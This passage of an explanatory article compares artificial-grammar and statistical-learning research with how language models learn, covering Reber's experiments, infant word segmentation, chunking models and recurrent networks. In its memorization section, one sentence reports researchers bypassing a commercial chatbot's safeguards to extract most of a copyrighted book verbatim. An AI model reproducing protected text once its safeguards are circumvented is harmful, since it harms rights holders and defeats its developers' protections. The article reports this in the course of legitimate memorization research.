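# What implicit statistical learning research says about understanding in text-trained models

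## Learning a grammar without being taught its rules

Implicit learning means picking up regularities without intending to, so that the resulting knowledge is hard to put into words. The usual example is native speakers, most of whom follow the grammar of their language though few can explain it. Psychologists have studied implicit learning in the laboratory since the 1960s, mostly by showing people strings of letters, syllables or shapes that follow undisclosed rules. A related field studies statistical learning, which is learning from how often and in what order things occur together. Both fields are relevant to language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, because these networks also learn from sequences without being given the rules. People disagree about whether such a network understands text or has only become familiar with its surface, and psychologists have debated much the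 same question about their human subjects for nearly sixty years.

The definition above follows one that Dianne Berry and Zoltán Dienes gave in 1993. There are many others, and Cleeremans and Dienes's *Computational Models of Implicit Learning* mentions a 1998 overview that listed eleven. Stricter definitions require the knowledge to be unconscious, which is much harder to establish than people's difficulty in expressing it.

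### Reber's experiment

The psychologist Arthur Reber introduced the term "implicit learning" in his 1967 paper "Implicit learning of artificial grammars". Paul Reber, Batterink and colleagues explain in *Implicit Learning* that the linguist Noam Chomsky had begun to model language with formal grammars, which looked so complex that a newborn might have no hope of learning them. One response was to suppose that people are born with a universal grammar in the brain. Arthur Reber, then a graduate student at Brown University, tried instead to study the learning in the laboratory, using a grammar small enough for the purpose. Rebuschat and Monaghan, in *Aligning implicit learning and statistical learning*, quote him recalling that he meant the work as a counterweight to Chomsky's view, which he thought "deeply flawed".

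An artificial grammar is a small set of rules invented to generate strings for an experiment. Reber used a finite-state grammar, which is a set of states joined by arrows, each marked with a letter. Following the arrows from the start to the exit and writing down their letters produces a legal string. Schiff and Katan (2014) walk through his diagram in *Does complexity matter?*, where VXVS is legal but VXVV is not, because no arrow marked V leaves the state reached after VXV.

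Reber first had one group memorize strings from the grammar and a control group memorize random strings of the same five letters. According to *Implicit Statistical Learning of Language and Music* (Poulin-Charronnat and Tillmann, 2024), the control group reached a plateau while the grammar group kept improving. Something about the grammatical strings made them easier to retain, but the result did not show what.

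Reber then added the test that later researchers copied. Participants memorized strings from the grammar without knowing that the strings followed rules. They were then told that there were rules, but not what the rules were, and asked to sort new strings into legal and illegal ones. They sorted well above chance but could not describe the rules, which led Reber to call the learning implicit. Later researchers drew out more knowledge by asking narrower questions, so the poor verbal reports are less decisive as evidence of implicit learning than they first seemed.

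The effect is reliable but modest. Schiff and Katan collected 56 experiments on ten grammars. In their table, Reber's five students scored 73.5 percent correct, but most groups scored between 55 and 70 percent, and adults typically score about 65. Some groups showed no detectable learning. 74 students in one experiment scored 49 percent, and 15 children with an average age of seven scored 47. Performance also correlated significantly with the grammar's complexity, which Schiff and Katan measured by its topological entropy, roughly the rate at which the number of possible sequences grows as they get longer.

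When half the test strings are legal, researchers usually compare scores with 50 percent, the score that guessing would give. Another possible baseline is the score of an untrained group, but *The use of control groups in artificial grammar learning* reports biases in such groups' scores, including those in earlier published experiments, and rejects the method as unsound. Because the baseline is open to dispute, a score only a few points above 50 percent is weaker evidence of learning than one near 70.

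*Exploring variation between artificial grammar learning experiments*, a meta-analysis of 78 studies by Trotter, Monaghan and colleagues, reviews several ways a learner can score well without learning the rule. A test string may repeat all or part of a training string, begin the same way, or resemble it overall. If an experiment allows any of these, correct answers cannot prove that the learner acquired the grammar.

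### A small grammar to work with

A grammar much smaller than Reber's is enough to show the difficulty. It has four states and five letters, and every string starts in state 1.

| State | Letter | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | 2 |
| 1 | V | 3 |
| 2 | P | 2 (stays) |
| 2 | X | 4 |
| 3 | X | 3 (stays) |
| 3 | P | 4 |
| 4 | S | end of string |

Legal strings include TXS, TPXS and TPPXS, which pass through state 2, and VPS, VXPS and VXXPS, which pass through state 3. After an opening T, the letter P may repeat any number of times and X must come just before the S. After an opening V, P and X swap roles.

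The strings TPS, VXS and TXPS are illegal, although every adjacent pair of letters in them occurs in some legal string. TPS, for instance, combines TP, which occurs in TPXS, with PS, which occurs in VPS. But the letters that can follow P depend on what came before it. After TP the grammar is still in state 2, where only P or X can follow, while after VP it is in state 4, where only S can.

The gap between knowing the legal pairs and knowing the grammar widens quickly as strings get longer. For each length *n* of three or more letters, the grammar generates exactly two strings. Someone who knew only the possible first letters, the final S and the legal pairs would accept 2^(*n*−1) strings, which is four at length three and 32 at length six. That person's score on a test would depend on which illegal strings it included. They would do no better than chance if the illegal strings were all ones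 they would accept, but would score 100 percent if the illegal strings all contained impossible pairs such as TV or SX.

Rejecting TPS does not show that a learner tracks states, either. In this grammar, the last two letters always identify the current state, so a learner who had memorized the legal triples would make no mistakes. Such a learner would reject TPS, VXS, and TXPS because no legal string contains the triples TPS, VXS, or TXP. To distinguish knowledge of states from memorized fragments, an experimenter would need a grammar in which the next letter can depend on a letter further back than the last two.

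### Reaction times, infants and a merger of names

Grammaticality judgments have a drawback as a measure of implicit learning, because the experimenter has to tell participants that rules exist, which invites them to look for the rules. The experimenter doesn't have to mention rules in the serial reaction-time task, which Mary Jo Nissen and Peter Bullemer introduced in 1987. A mark appears at one of several places on a screen, following a repeating sequence, and the participant presses the matching key as fast as possible. People speed up with practice but slow down when the experimenter switches to a different sequence without warning, so the gain cannot come only from being used to the keys. Nissen and Bullemer found this learning even in patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder. In 1991, Axel Cleeremans and James McClelland made the task more like Reber's by using a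 finite-state grammar to determine the likely next position and mixing in occasional positions that broke it. Quick responses in this task reflect anticipation of the next event, as Cleeremans and Dienes explain, so it resembles language-model training more closely than judging strings does.

Statistical learning research began separately, among researchers who wanted to know how babies begin to acquire a language. In 1996 Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport showed that eight-month-olds could pick out the "words" of an invented language from an unbroken stream of syllables, using only which syllables tended to follow which. Infants cannot sort strings or describe rules, so the experimenters measured how long they listened to different sounds. The statistical-learning studies reviewed in Uddén and Männel's *Artificial Grammar Learning and Its Neurobiology in Relation to Language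 Processing* (2018) also often include no test on new items, which limits what their results show. An infant who tells a familiar word from a scrambled one has learned something about the stream, but has not applied it to anything new.

In *Implicit learning and statistical learning*, Perruchet and Pacton (2006) argued that the two fields were studying one phenomenon. The fields already clearly overlapped. Saffran had generated an artificial language with a finite-state grammar, and Aslin had used the reaction-time task. Both fields had moved beyond letters and syllables to tones and shapes, and both had found that people learn less when a second task occupies their attention. In the same year, Christopher Conway and Morten Christiansen proposed the joint name "implicit statistical learning".

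The merger has gone further in name than in practice. Christiansen's 2019 review, *Implicit Statistical Learning*, still described separate literatures with little exchange between them, one tending to explain learning by stored fragments and the other by probabilities. Rebuschat and Monaghan, introducing a set of papers meant to close the gap, report that the psychologist Gary Dell suggested calling the common subject simply "learning".

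### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network trained on text to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The network is a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on a very large collection of adjustable numbers, its weights. It takes a run of tokens as input and produces a probability for every token that might come next. During training, a program compares these probabilities with the token that really came next in the text and shifts the weights slightly so as to make that token more probable. In symbols, the program tries to reduce the average of

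−log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁),

where *x*ₜ is the actual token at position *t* and *p* is the probability that the network gave it in view of everything before. The penalty is small when the network gave the right token a high probability and large when it gave it a low one. To produce text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the network again.

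Suppose a developer trained a small network this way on legal strings from the four-state grammar, with one token per letter. After TP, a successful network would divide nearly all the probability between P and X, while after VP it would put nearly all of it on S. A network that used only the last letter would make the same prediction in both cases and would sometimes write TPS. The training procedure doesn't refer to states, so if the network comes to distinguish them, it does so because the distinction improves prediction.

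After this stage, developers train commercial models further. They fine-tune them, which means adjusting the weights again, often on examples of good answers to questions and requests. They also use reinforcement learning to make the models more likely to produce the kinds of output that human raters or automatic checks have scored highly. A finished chatbot's answers about a grammar reflect all of this training, so its success or failure is weak evidence of what next-token prediction does alone.

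A model can use examples in its prompt, the text it continues or answers, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. There are thus two obvious ways to give a model Reber's task. An experimenter can fine-tune it on the training strings or list them in the prompt, then ask about new ones. The prompt version is easier to run, but it leaves every training string available during the test, whereas Reber's participants had to rely on memory.

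### What the comparison can support

People in these experiments see tens of strings, while the largest language models train on trillions of tokens. People also arrive with years of language experience and a knowledge of the alphabet, and a model's training text may well include published papers on artificial grammars, with their strings and diagrams. A person and a model could therefore get the same score while learning in different ways, and a higher score for one would not show that it learns better from the same evidence. Comparing their scores would also reveal nothing about consciousness.

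Even for people, findings about learning letter strings may not apply to learning language. Uddén and Männel point out that many artificial grammars lack the nested phrases and word classes that real grammars depend on.

The comparison does support using psychologists' tests on text-trained models. If a string can be judged from its pairs of letters, a correct judgment is poor evidence that a student or a neural network has learned the grammar. Psychologists have spent decades finding such shortcuts in their test materials and designing new ones without them, and that work applies to any learner that can take the test.

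"Does it understand?" is too broad a question for any of these tests. It becomes manageable as four narrower ones:

1. Can the learner judge new items? A learner of the small grammar should accept VXXXPS and reject VXXXS without having seen either.
2. Can it carry the structure to new symbols? If M, R, K, B and F replace T, V, P, X and S, then TPPXS becomes MKKBF, which shares no letter with anything in training.
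3. Can it state what it knows, for instance that X must come just before the S in any string that opens with T?
4. Can it connect form to meaning?

Success at judging strings, stating rules or understanding meaning does not guarantee success at the others. Reber's participants could judge new strings but could not state the rules. A language model might instead recite a correct description of a finite-state grammar from its training text and then misjudge the strings. Strings such as TPPXS refer to nothing, so researchers cannot use them to test whether a learner understands meaning. They need a language that refers to something, such as Brocanto, an invented language whose nouns stand for the objects in a board game and whose verbs stand for the moves. Participants learn it by playing the game.

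## Transition counts, fragments and remembered examples

Psychologists have proposed three ways people could succeed at Reber's task and similar tasks without learning the grammar. They might count how often one symbol follows another, remember short fragments, or compare each new item with whole examples they saw earlier. A network trained on text could also do any of these.

### Finding words by transitional probability

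Speech has no reliable pauses between words, so an infant needs some other way to find out where words begin and end. One clue is transitional probability, the chance that one item follows another, given that the first has occurred:

P(Y | X) = (number of times Y follows X) / (number of times X occurs)

In the phrase "pretty baby", *ty* follows *pre* more reliably than *ba* follows *ty*, because many different words can come after "pretty". Transitional probability differs from frequency. QU is an uncommon pair in English because Q is a rare letter, but the transitional probability from Q to U is close to 1.

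Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996) tested whether babies can use this clue in *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*. They played 24 infants two minutes of synthetic speech in a monotone, without pauses or stresses. It contained 180 words, made by repeating four invented words, such as *bidaku* and *padoti*, in random order. Within a word, each syllable was always followed by the same next syllable, a transitional probability of 1.0. At the end of a word, any of the other three words could follow, so the probability fell to 0.33.

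The experimenters then repeated a single three-syllable item for as long as the infant kept looking towards a blinking light. Infants listened for 7.97 seconds on average to words from the stream, and for 8.85 seconds to the same syllables in orders that had never occurred. Another 24 infants were tested on a harder comparison between words and "part-words", which join the last syllable of one word to the first two of the next. These infants had heard the part-words during training, but they still listened longer to them than to words (7.60 seconds against 6.77). The researchers interpreted the extra listening as interest in something less familiar.

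Infants could have passed the part-word test by remembering the more frequent sequences rather than by tracking transitional probability, because each word occurred 45 times in the stream and each part-word only about 15 times. In 1998 the same researchers removed this difference in *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*. They used words and part-words that were equally frequent and differed only in transitional probability, and infants still told them apart. Learners can also use pair frequency, according to Aslin and Saffran (2025) in *Statistical learning*, so even a very simple stream offers more than one statistic to learn from.

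The size of the infant effect is uncertain. Black and Bergmann (2017), in *Quantifying Infants' Statistical Word Segmentation*, expressed each experiment's result as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference in listening times divided by their spread. The two original experiments had effects of 0.40 and 0.38. Seventeen experiments with much the same design averaged 0.21. All 68 results in the literature averaged 0.09, which is not reliably different from zero, although some of those experiments deliberately made stress or another cue conflict with the transitional probabilities. Among the seventeen, experiments using synthetic speech averaged 0.32 and those using naturally spoken syllables averaged 0.02. The typical experiment tested 22 infants, but it would have needed 53 for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

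In a later, more favorable meta-analysis, *Statistical Learning of Language*, Isbilen and Christiansen (2022) found robust learning in infants across 25 years of research. They also found significant publication bias, so the published averages are probably too high. The data were insufficient to determine whether longer exposure or stronger transitional probabilities improve learning, as theories in the field generally assume.

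*Evaluating unsupervised word segmentation in adults* (Hartshorne and Ricketts, 2022) pooled 130 studies with about 11,000 participants. People scored above chance overall but did worse when the wrong answer was a part-word. Most of the other estimates were too imprecise to show which learning process people use.

An above-chance score can also rest on very little knowledge. In a 1997 experiment by Saffran and colleagues, adults colored a picture while a 21-minute stream of six invented words played in the background. They later picked the word over a non-word 58.6 percent of the time. Perruchet and Vinter (1998) point out in *PARSER* that a person who had learned only one of the six words would do almost as well. The test paired each word with each of six non-words, making 36 pairs. Such a person would get six pairs right from knowledge and half of the other 30 right by guessing, for an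 expected score of 58.3 percent.

### Fragments

In 1990 Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau directly tested how much fragments contribute to artificial grammar learning. One group studied whole strings as usual, while another saw only the pairs of letters from those strings. A list of separate pairs contains almost no information about a grammar except which pairs are legal. Both groups then judged whole strings, and their scores did not differ significantly. Perruchet (2008) adds in *Implicit Learning* that later experiments confirmed the importance of pairs but found that people also learn which letters can begin or end a string and where in the string a pair may occur.

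A fragment stored as one unit is called a chunk. Any account based on chunks has to explain how people come to store useful ones, since most ways of cutting up a stream of speech cut through words. Perruchet and Vinter's computer model, PARSER, manages this without calculating a single transitional probability. It keeps a list of units, at first only single syllables, and gives each a weight. It then works through the stream by repeating four operations:

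1. **Form a unit.** The program takes the next one, two or three units together, choosing the number at random. If the combination is new, it joins the list with a weight of 1.
2. **Strengthen.** Existing units that the program used in this step gain 0.5.
3. **Interfere.** Units that contain one of the same syllables, but that the program did not use, lose 0.005.
4. **Decay.** Every older unit loses 0.05. A combination whose weight reaches zero disappears.

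Only a unit with a weight of at least 1 can count as a single item when the program reads the next piece of the stream. Units that survive therefore change how the program divides what follows, so longer units can form from shorter ones.

Perruchet and Vinter follow one step in detail. After 44 syllables, the stream continued with *ba*, the end of the word *dutaba*, and then the whole word *bupada*. The program, which already had *bupa* on its list, combined *ba*, *bupa* and *da* into *babupada*, a unit that straddles a word boundary. The weight of *bupa* rose from 1.58 to 2.03, a gain of 0.5 less 0.05 for decay. The syllable *bu*, which the program had not used separately, fell from 3.50 to 3.445 through interference and decay. The mistaken unit started with a weight of 1, so a single step of decay was enough to stop it from guiding perception. It would vanish within 20 steps unless the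 program encountered it again, whereas real words recur often enough to survive.

In 100 runs, PARSER needed an average of 2,064 syllables to bring all six words to the top of its list, while the human participants had heard 4,536. Because the model learns better than people do, Perruchet and Vinter had to let it process only 3 percent of the stream to match the scores from the coloring experiment. They offer that figure as an estimate of how little attention the task requires. They also had to raise the rate of forgetting for the infants' four-word language, because the program otherwise kept storing several words as one unit. People did better on the three words with the higher transitional probabilities (79 percent correct against 72), but PARSER showed no such difference.

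People seem to form chunks of this kind in letter strings as well. In *The formation of structurally relevant units in artificial grammar learning*, Perruchet, Vinter and colleagues (2002) asked 78 adults to mark the natural breaks in strings from a finite-state grammar, before and after training. Their divisions became more consistent with the grammar, and PARSER reproduced the change.

It is hard to tell from behavior whether people store chunks or track transitions. Interference weakens a chunk when any of its syllables often occurs in other combinations, so the chunk's weight comes to reflect transitional probability as well as frequency. The 1998 infant experiment therefore does not rule out chunk storage.

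Ansgar Endress and Jacques Mehler tested a case where the two accounts predict different results. They used words with the patterns ABX, YBC and AZC, where each letter stands for a syllable. Together these words contain every pairwise relation in ABC, a "phantom word" that never occurs. A learner who tracks only relations between syllables should find ABC as acceptable as the real words, while a learner who stores chunks should prefer the real words. Participants did not prefer the real words. *Beyond transitional probability computations* acknowledges that this result conflicts with PARSER, but adds that a failure to find a difference can have many causes. Jessop, Pine and Gobet (2025), in *Chunk-based incremental processing and learning*, describe a newer chunking model that reproduces seven published effects. One of these is a preference for real words over phantom words, so the human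 evidence on this point is in dispute.

Whether people learn chunks or transitional probabilities may depend on the conditions of learning. Franco and Destrebecqz (2012), in *Chunking or not chunking?*, had people touch a target that jumped between 12 screen positions in short recurring sequences. Participants then moved on to a second set of sequences, and for some of them the old sequences now appeared across the boundaries between new ones. Old chunks should interfere with learning the new sequences, whereas someone tracking transitions would only need to adjust the strength of each transition. Participants learned the sequences as units when the display gave cues to where they began and ended, but without cues their performance followed the transitional probabilities.

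### Whole examples

Lee Brooks proposed in 1978 that people in Reber's task store the training strings whole and accept a new string if it resembles one of them. This would usually work, because legal test strings tend to look more like the training strings than illegal ones do.

John Vokey and Brooks separated resemblance from legality in 1992. They counted a test string as similar if it differed from some training string by only one letter, and they included similar and dissimilar strings in both the legal and illegal sets. People accepted similar strings more often than dissimilar ones with the same legal status. They also accepted legal strings more often than illegal ones that were equally similar, and the two effects usually added together. Critics argued in 1994 that strings differing by one letter also share most of their fragments, so the similarity effect might come from memory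 for fragments. In his review, Perruchet accepts, based on later experiments, that memory for particular examples makes some independent contribution. He also reports a consensus that examples cannot explain everything, because people's judgments reflect what they have picked up from many strings at once.

### When familiarity points to the wrong answer

The small grammar from the previous section shows how much familiarity can mislead. Suppose a learner studies five legal strings: TXS, TPXS, TPPXS, VPS and VXPS. The letter pair XS occurs three times, TP, PX and PS occur twice each, and TX, PP, VP, VX and XP occur once each.

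The learner then judges VXXPS, which is new and legal, and TPS, which is illegal. The pairs in VXXPS are VX, XX, XP and PS, which occurred 1, 0, 1 and 2 times in training, for a mean of 1.0. The pairs in TPS are TP and PS, which each occurred twice, for a mean of 2.0. A learner relying on familiar pairs would accept the illegal string and reject the legal one.

These means are a simple version of chunk strength, the average number of times that a test string's fragments appeared in the training strings. Researchers usually count triples as well as pairs, which lowers the scores to 0.71 for VXXPS and 1.33 for TPS, so TPS still scores higher. TPS also scores higher on transitional probabilities, because VXXPS contains the pair XX, which never occurs in the training strings. By the one-letter test, TPS is again more similar to the training strings, since it differs by a single letter from both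 TXS and VPS, while VXXPS differs in four places from TPPXS, the only training string of the same length.

A careful learner might reasonably reject VXXPS, because the five strings don't prove that the X after an opening V can repeat. Experimenters therefore need enough training strings to make the rule learnable, and test strings for which judging by familiarity and judging by the rule give different answers.

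A crossed design supplies such strings by combining legal and illegal with high and low chunk strength. The small grammar allows a miniature version:

| Mean pair frequency | Legal | Illegal |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | TPPPXS | VPXPXS |
| 1.0 | VXXPS | TXXPS |

Someone who judges only by pairs will accept both strings in the upper row and reject both in the lower. Someone who knows the grammar will accept both strings in the left column and reject both in the right. If people use both kinds of knowledge, they should accept TPPPXS most often and TXXPS least often.

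Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire used a full-sized design of this kind in 1996. People accepted strings with high chunk strength more often, whether or not they were legal, and accepted legal strings more often than illegal ones when chunk strength was equal. Patients with amnesia showed the same pattern as healthy participants, so neither effect seems to need conscious memory of the training strings. Knowlton and Squire concluded that people learn something about the rules as well as the fragments.

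An ordinary finite-state grammar makes it difficult to separate the two completely. *Cross-cultural differences in implicit learning of chunks versus symmetries* (Ling, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) used a rule that links distant positions. Each string had ten spoken Chinese syllables, and each syllable's tone belonged to one of two classes, *ping* or *ze*. The last five syllables inverted the classes of the first five in order, so if the first syllable was *ping*, the sixth had to be *ze*. Adjacent pairs give no information about this relation. The researchers also balanced the legal and illegal test strings for pairs, triples, fragments at the beginning and end, and patterns of repetition.

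After hearing 48 strings three times each, 17 Chinese participants judged 54 percent of new strings correctly, and 17 Western students of Chinese judged 53 percent correctly. Both scores were reliably above chance but lower than most scores in Reber's task. Two further experiments set the inversion rule against chunk strength. Chinese participants favored the rule over the chunks, and did so more strongly than Western participants, so how much people rely on structure rather than fragments depends partly on who is learning.

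### How much is left for rules to explain

Skeptics object to the crossed designs because two strings with equal chunk strength can still differ in familiarity in other ways. In the upper row of the table, TPPPXS and VPXPXS have the same mean pair frequency, but TPPPXS contains one triple that never occurred in training (PPP) and VPXPXS contains three (VPX, PXP and XPX). A learner who noticed unfamiliar triples would prefer TPPPXS, the legal string, without knowing the grammar. Theresa Johnstone and David Shanks made a similar objection in 1999 when they reanalyzed one of the experiments that had seemed to show rule learning.

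Skeptics have reason to doubt that participants learn the rule itself, because a rule can also change other features of the examples in ways that are easy to miss. In a 1990 experiment by Peter McGeorge and Mike Burton, participants did arithmetic on four-digit numbers that all contained one 3. They later tended to pick new numbers containing a 3 as ones they had seen, though they could not report anything about the digit. This looked like unconscious knowledge of a rule. Richard Wright and Burton then noticed that requiring a single 3 makes repeated digits less common. If the digits other than 3 are equally likely, about 69 percent of numbers with one 3 have four different digits, compared with 46 percent of numbers with no 3. At least some participants had succeeded by rejecting numbers with repeated digits.

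In 1992 Perruchet and colleagues found that people follow the pair frequencies in the strings they have studied. This contradicted a 1977 report by Arthur Reber and Selma Lewis, which had seemed to give Reber and his supporters a stronger argument. The training strings are only a sample of what a grammar generates, so some pairs will be more common in the sample than in the grammar as a whole. Reber and Lewis reported that people's knowledge followed the frequencies in the whole grammar, including strings they had never seen, which no count of the training strings could explain. Perruchet and colleagues traced this result to flaws in the procedure.

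Defenders of rule learning can answer that a critic can nearly always find some statistic that separates the legal strings from the illegal ones in a particular experiment, because, as Aslin and Saffran observe, a sequence contains an unlimited number of statistics. Finding one afterwards does not show that participants used it. Perruchet, who favors the statistical account, concedes that experiments can never prove the absence of implicit rule learning. He asks instead for a demonstration that people have learned something no statistical learning could approximate. The inversion experiment comes closer to that than the older designs, but a learner could also pass it by tracking which syllables occur together five places apart, and some would call that a statistic too.

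Fragments affect performance in almost every experiment that measures them, and they explain much of what early researchers attributed to rules. In better-controlled experiments, people also show some sensitivity to structure that adjacent fragments do not capture, though the effect is often only a few percentage points. Defenders of rule learning also cite people's success when all the letters are changed, but similarity between whole examples might explain that too.

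### Word pairs and stored passages in language models

Next-token training directly pushes a language model to learn transitional probabilities. A network that could use only the last token would minimize its training penalty by giving each possible next token exactly its transitional probability. In the five training strings above, P occurs five times, followed twice by X, twice by S and once by another P, so the network would give X and S a probability of 0.4 each after every P.

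Real language models seem to pass through a stage like this. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2022), Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen compared the predictions of several types of network at successive points in training. Early predictions mostly reflected how common each token was. The predictions then moved closer to the transitional probabilities between neighboring tokens, and later away from them as the networks began to use more of the context. Nora Belrose and colleagues reported a similar order for larger models in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024).

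Short fragments still describe much of what a trained model does. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024), Timothy Nguyen compared models' predictions with rules based on counts of short token sequences in the training data. The model's top choice matched the best-fitting rule's top choice for about four fifths of predictions on simple children's stories and two thirds on Wikipedia text. Nguyen chose the rule for each prediction after seeing what the model had predicted, which favors fragments, as some reanalyses of the human experiments also do. The results show that fragment counts can often describe a prediction, but not that the model used them to make it.

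Language models also store whole examples, far more than any participant in Reber's task could. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues measured this in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They gave a model a short passage from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 tokens exactly. For passages covering 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least a 50 percent chance of doing so. That requires an average probability of about 0.986 for each token, which is far too high to come from guessing how a sentence might continue. They found much less memorization for most of the books they tested.

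Commercial chatbots can also reproduce long texts. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues bypassed the safeguards against this in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and recovered about 96 percent of the same Harry Potter book nearly word for word. Repetition partly explains why famous books are so vulnerable. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that models are more likely to reproduce a passage the more often it appears in the training data. Larger models also reproduced more, as did models given a longer stretch of the original as a prompt.

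Correctly continuing a well-known passage is therefore poor evidence that a model could handle a new one, and so is correctly answering test questions that were in its training data. But stored text cannot account for most of what a model predicts well. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues estimated how much a model can store by training networks on random strings, which contain no regularities to learn. The networks retained about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights could hold around 3.6 gigabytes, while developers train models of that size on tens of terabytes of text.

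## Predicting the next symbol and tracking hidden states

In the five training strings used above (TXS, TPXS, TPPXS, VPS and VXPS), S follows P two times in five. But in the grammar that generated them, S never follows P if the string starts with T and always follows P if it starts with V, so the two-in-five average is wrong for both kinds of string.

The training penalty is the average of −log *p*. On the letters that follow P, a network that used only the last letter would have an average penalty of 1.05. A network that tracked the grammar's current state would be certain of S in state 4 and would divide its probability between only X and P in state 2, so its penalty would fall to 0.38. Next-letter training therefore rewards a network for tracking states.

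It also rewards patterns that occur by chance. A network that used the last two letters would reach 0.28 on these strings, beating the one that tracks states. This is because PP is always followed by X in this small sample, even though the grammar also allows a third P.

### The simple recurrent network

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman introduced the simple recurrent network, which predicts the next item from the current item and a copy of its own previous internal state. Its input units mark the current letter, its output units give each possible next letter a score, and the "hidden" units between them hold the internal state. At each step *t* the program calculates

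*h*ₜ = *f*(*A* *x*ₜ + *B* *h*ₜ₋₁ + *a*)

*y*ₜ = *f*(*C* *h*ₜ + *c*)

Here *x*ₜ is a list with a 1 for the current letter and a 0 for every other letter, *h*ₜ holds the values of the hidden units, *h*ₜ₋₁ is the copy from the step before, and *y*ₜ holds the scores for the next letter. *A*, *B* and *C* are tables of weights, *a* and *c* are further adjustable numbers, and *f* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. After each letter, the program compares *y*ₜ with the letter that came next and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It treats the copied state as another input and doesn't trace the error back through earlier steps.

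The copy allows the same letter to have different effects. In the small grammar, an opening T and an opening V would leave different patterns in the hidden units. When P arrives, the first equation combines it with the existing pattern. The second equation can then turn one result into a prediction of P or X and the other into a prediction of S.

Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), in *Graded State Machines*, trained a network with only three hidden units on 60,000 strings from one of Reber's grammars. They counted a string as accepted if the network gave every letter in it a score above 0.3. The network accepted all 20,000 legal test strings. It also accepted the 260 legal strings in a set of 130,000 random ones and rejected the rest. It predicted correctly throughout strings of around 100 letters, although no training string was longer than 30.

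The researchers then recorded the activity of the hidden units after each letter and grouped similar patterns. The groups matched the states of the grammar, regardless of which letter had just come in. Within a group, the patterns differed slightly depending on the path that led there, which is why the researchers called the network a "graded" state machine.

A network with 15 hidden units can predict just as well, but in the one Servan-Schreiber and colleagues examined, only two of the grammar's states had a single group of activation patterns. Each of the other states had several groups, depending on the letter that led into it. They considered one group per state the exception, but Cleeremans and Dienes present it as the general result of training. A network can thus behave exactly as the grammar requires without having one internal state for each of the grammar's states.

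### The order of learning

The network acquires context gradually, and Servan-Schreiber and colleagues distinguished three phases:

1. **Single letters.** The network ignores the copied state and predicts everything that can follow the current letter. The hidden patterns are still changing too much for the copy to be a reliable signal, so adjustments to its weights cancel out.
2. **The letter before.** Each letter now leaves a stable pattern, and the network begins to treat the same letter differently depending on what preceded it.
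3. **Longer paths.** Small differences left by earlier letters begin to affect the predictions.

The phases are points on a continuum. When the researchers compared a network's predictions with probabilities based on zero to six previous letters, the best match moved steadily from shorter to longer contexts during training. Chang and Bergen's language models went through a similar sequence.

Some of what the network learned in the third phase was not in the grammar. The researchers used only strings of three to eight letters here, so the possible next letters near the end of a string depended on how many more letters the string could have. The network learned this limit. After TSSXXV it predicted P or V, but after TSSSXXV, which is one letter longer, it predicted only V. Predicting only V is correct for the training set but wrong for the grammar, which has no maximum length. In 165 predictions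 on 22 strings held back from training, the network predicted a wrong letter in 10 cases and missed a possible one in another 10.

### The fit to human reaction times

People also seem to pick up short contexts first. In *Learning the Structure of Event Sequences*, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991) had six people each respond 60,000 times over 20 sessions of the grammar-based reaction-time task introduced earlier. On 15 percent of trials, the program replaced the grammatical position with a random one. Participants thought the study was about practice and motor skill.

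In the first two sessions, the probability of each position given only the one before best predicted participants' reaction times. Longer contexts became more important later. When two sequences differed only in the position three steps back, people responded faster to the continuation that fitted the grammar, by 11 milliseconds in the first eight sessions and 23 in the last eight. The experimenters found no sensitivity to the position four steps back.

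Cleeremans and Dienes report that a simple recurrent network, with an added mechanism for the brief effects of recent trials, accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in reaction times. The fit is close, but researchers can adjust settings such as a model's learning rate and number of hidden units until its results resemble the data. Cleeremans and Dienes therefore recommend asking how a model behaves across its whole range of settings, and whether that typical behavior looks human.

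The simple recurrent network does less well by this standard. Its main competitor, the buffer network, has no copied state and takes the last few items directly as input from a fixed memory buffer. In 1993 Cleeremans found that people and the buffer network could learn a relation between two events separated by random ones, but the recurrent network could not. Gustav Kuhn and Dienes later used eight-note tunes in which the last four notes inverted the first four. People came to like new tunes that followed the rule, whether or not they contained familiar fragments. The recurrent network could match their scores with suitable settings, but it tended to rely on neighboring notes. The buffer network gave human-like results across more of its settings.

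Recurrent networks also forget more easily than people do. If B is followed by V early in training and by X later, the network unlearns BV as it learns BX. A chunking model matches people better on this, but current chunking models cannot learn the distant relations in the tunes, so none of these models reproduces all the human findings. The recurrent network's knowledge is also tied to particular letters, and Dienes and colleagues had to add a layer before it could handle a new set of letters.

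### Why distant relations get lost

Distant relations are hard for the network to learn because it is trained to predict the next letter. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues built a grammar in which every string begins and ends with the same letter, either T or P, and the same smaller grammar generates everything in between. The first letter therefore helps predict only the last one. Training pushes the network to make the same predictions in the middle of the string whether it began with T or P. This tends to make the network's hidden patterns the same too, which erases the information needed to predict the last letter. After 900,000 training strings, the network clearly favored the right final letter 75 percent of the time and the wrong one 6 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, it did not clearly favor either.

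The researchers then made some of the middle letters slightly more or less likely depending on the first letter. The first letter now helped to predict part of the middle as well as the ending. The network chose the right ending every time, even on test strings without this difference in probabilities. They argue that natural language has the same kind of dependence. In "The dogs that chased the cat are playful", the verb "are" has to agree with "dogs", several words earlier. A pack of dogs tends to chase different things than a single dog does, so the plural also helps to predict the words in between.

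### People and networks on harder grammars

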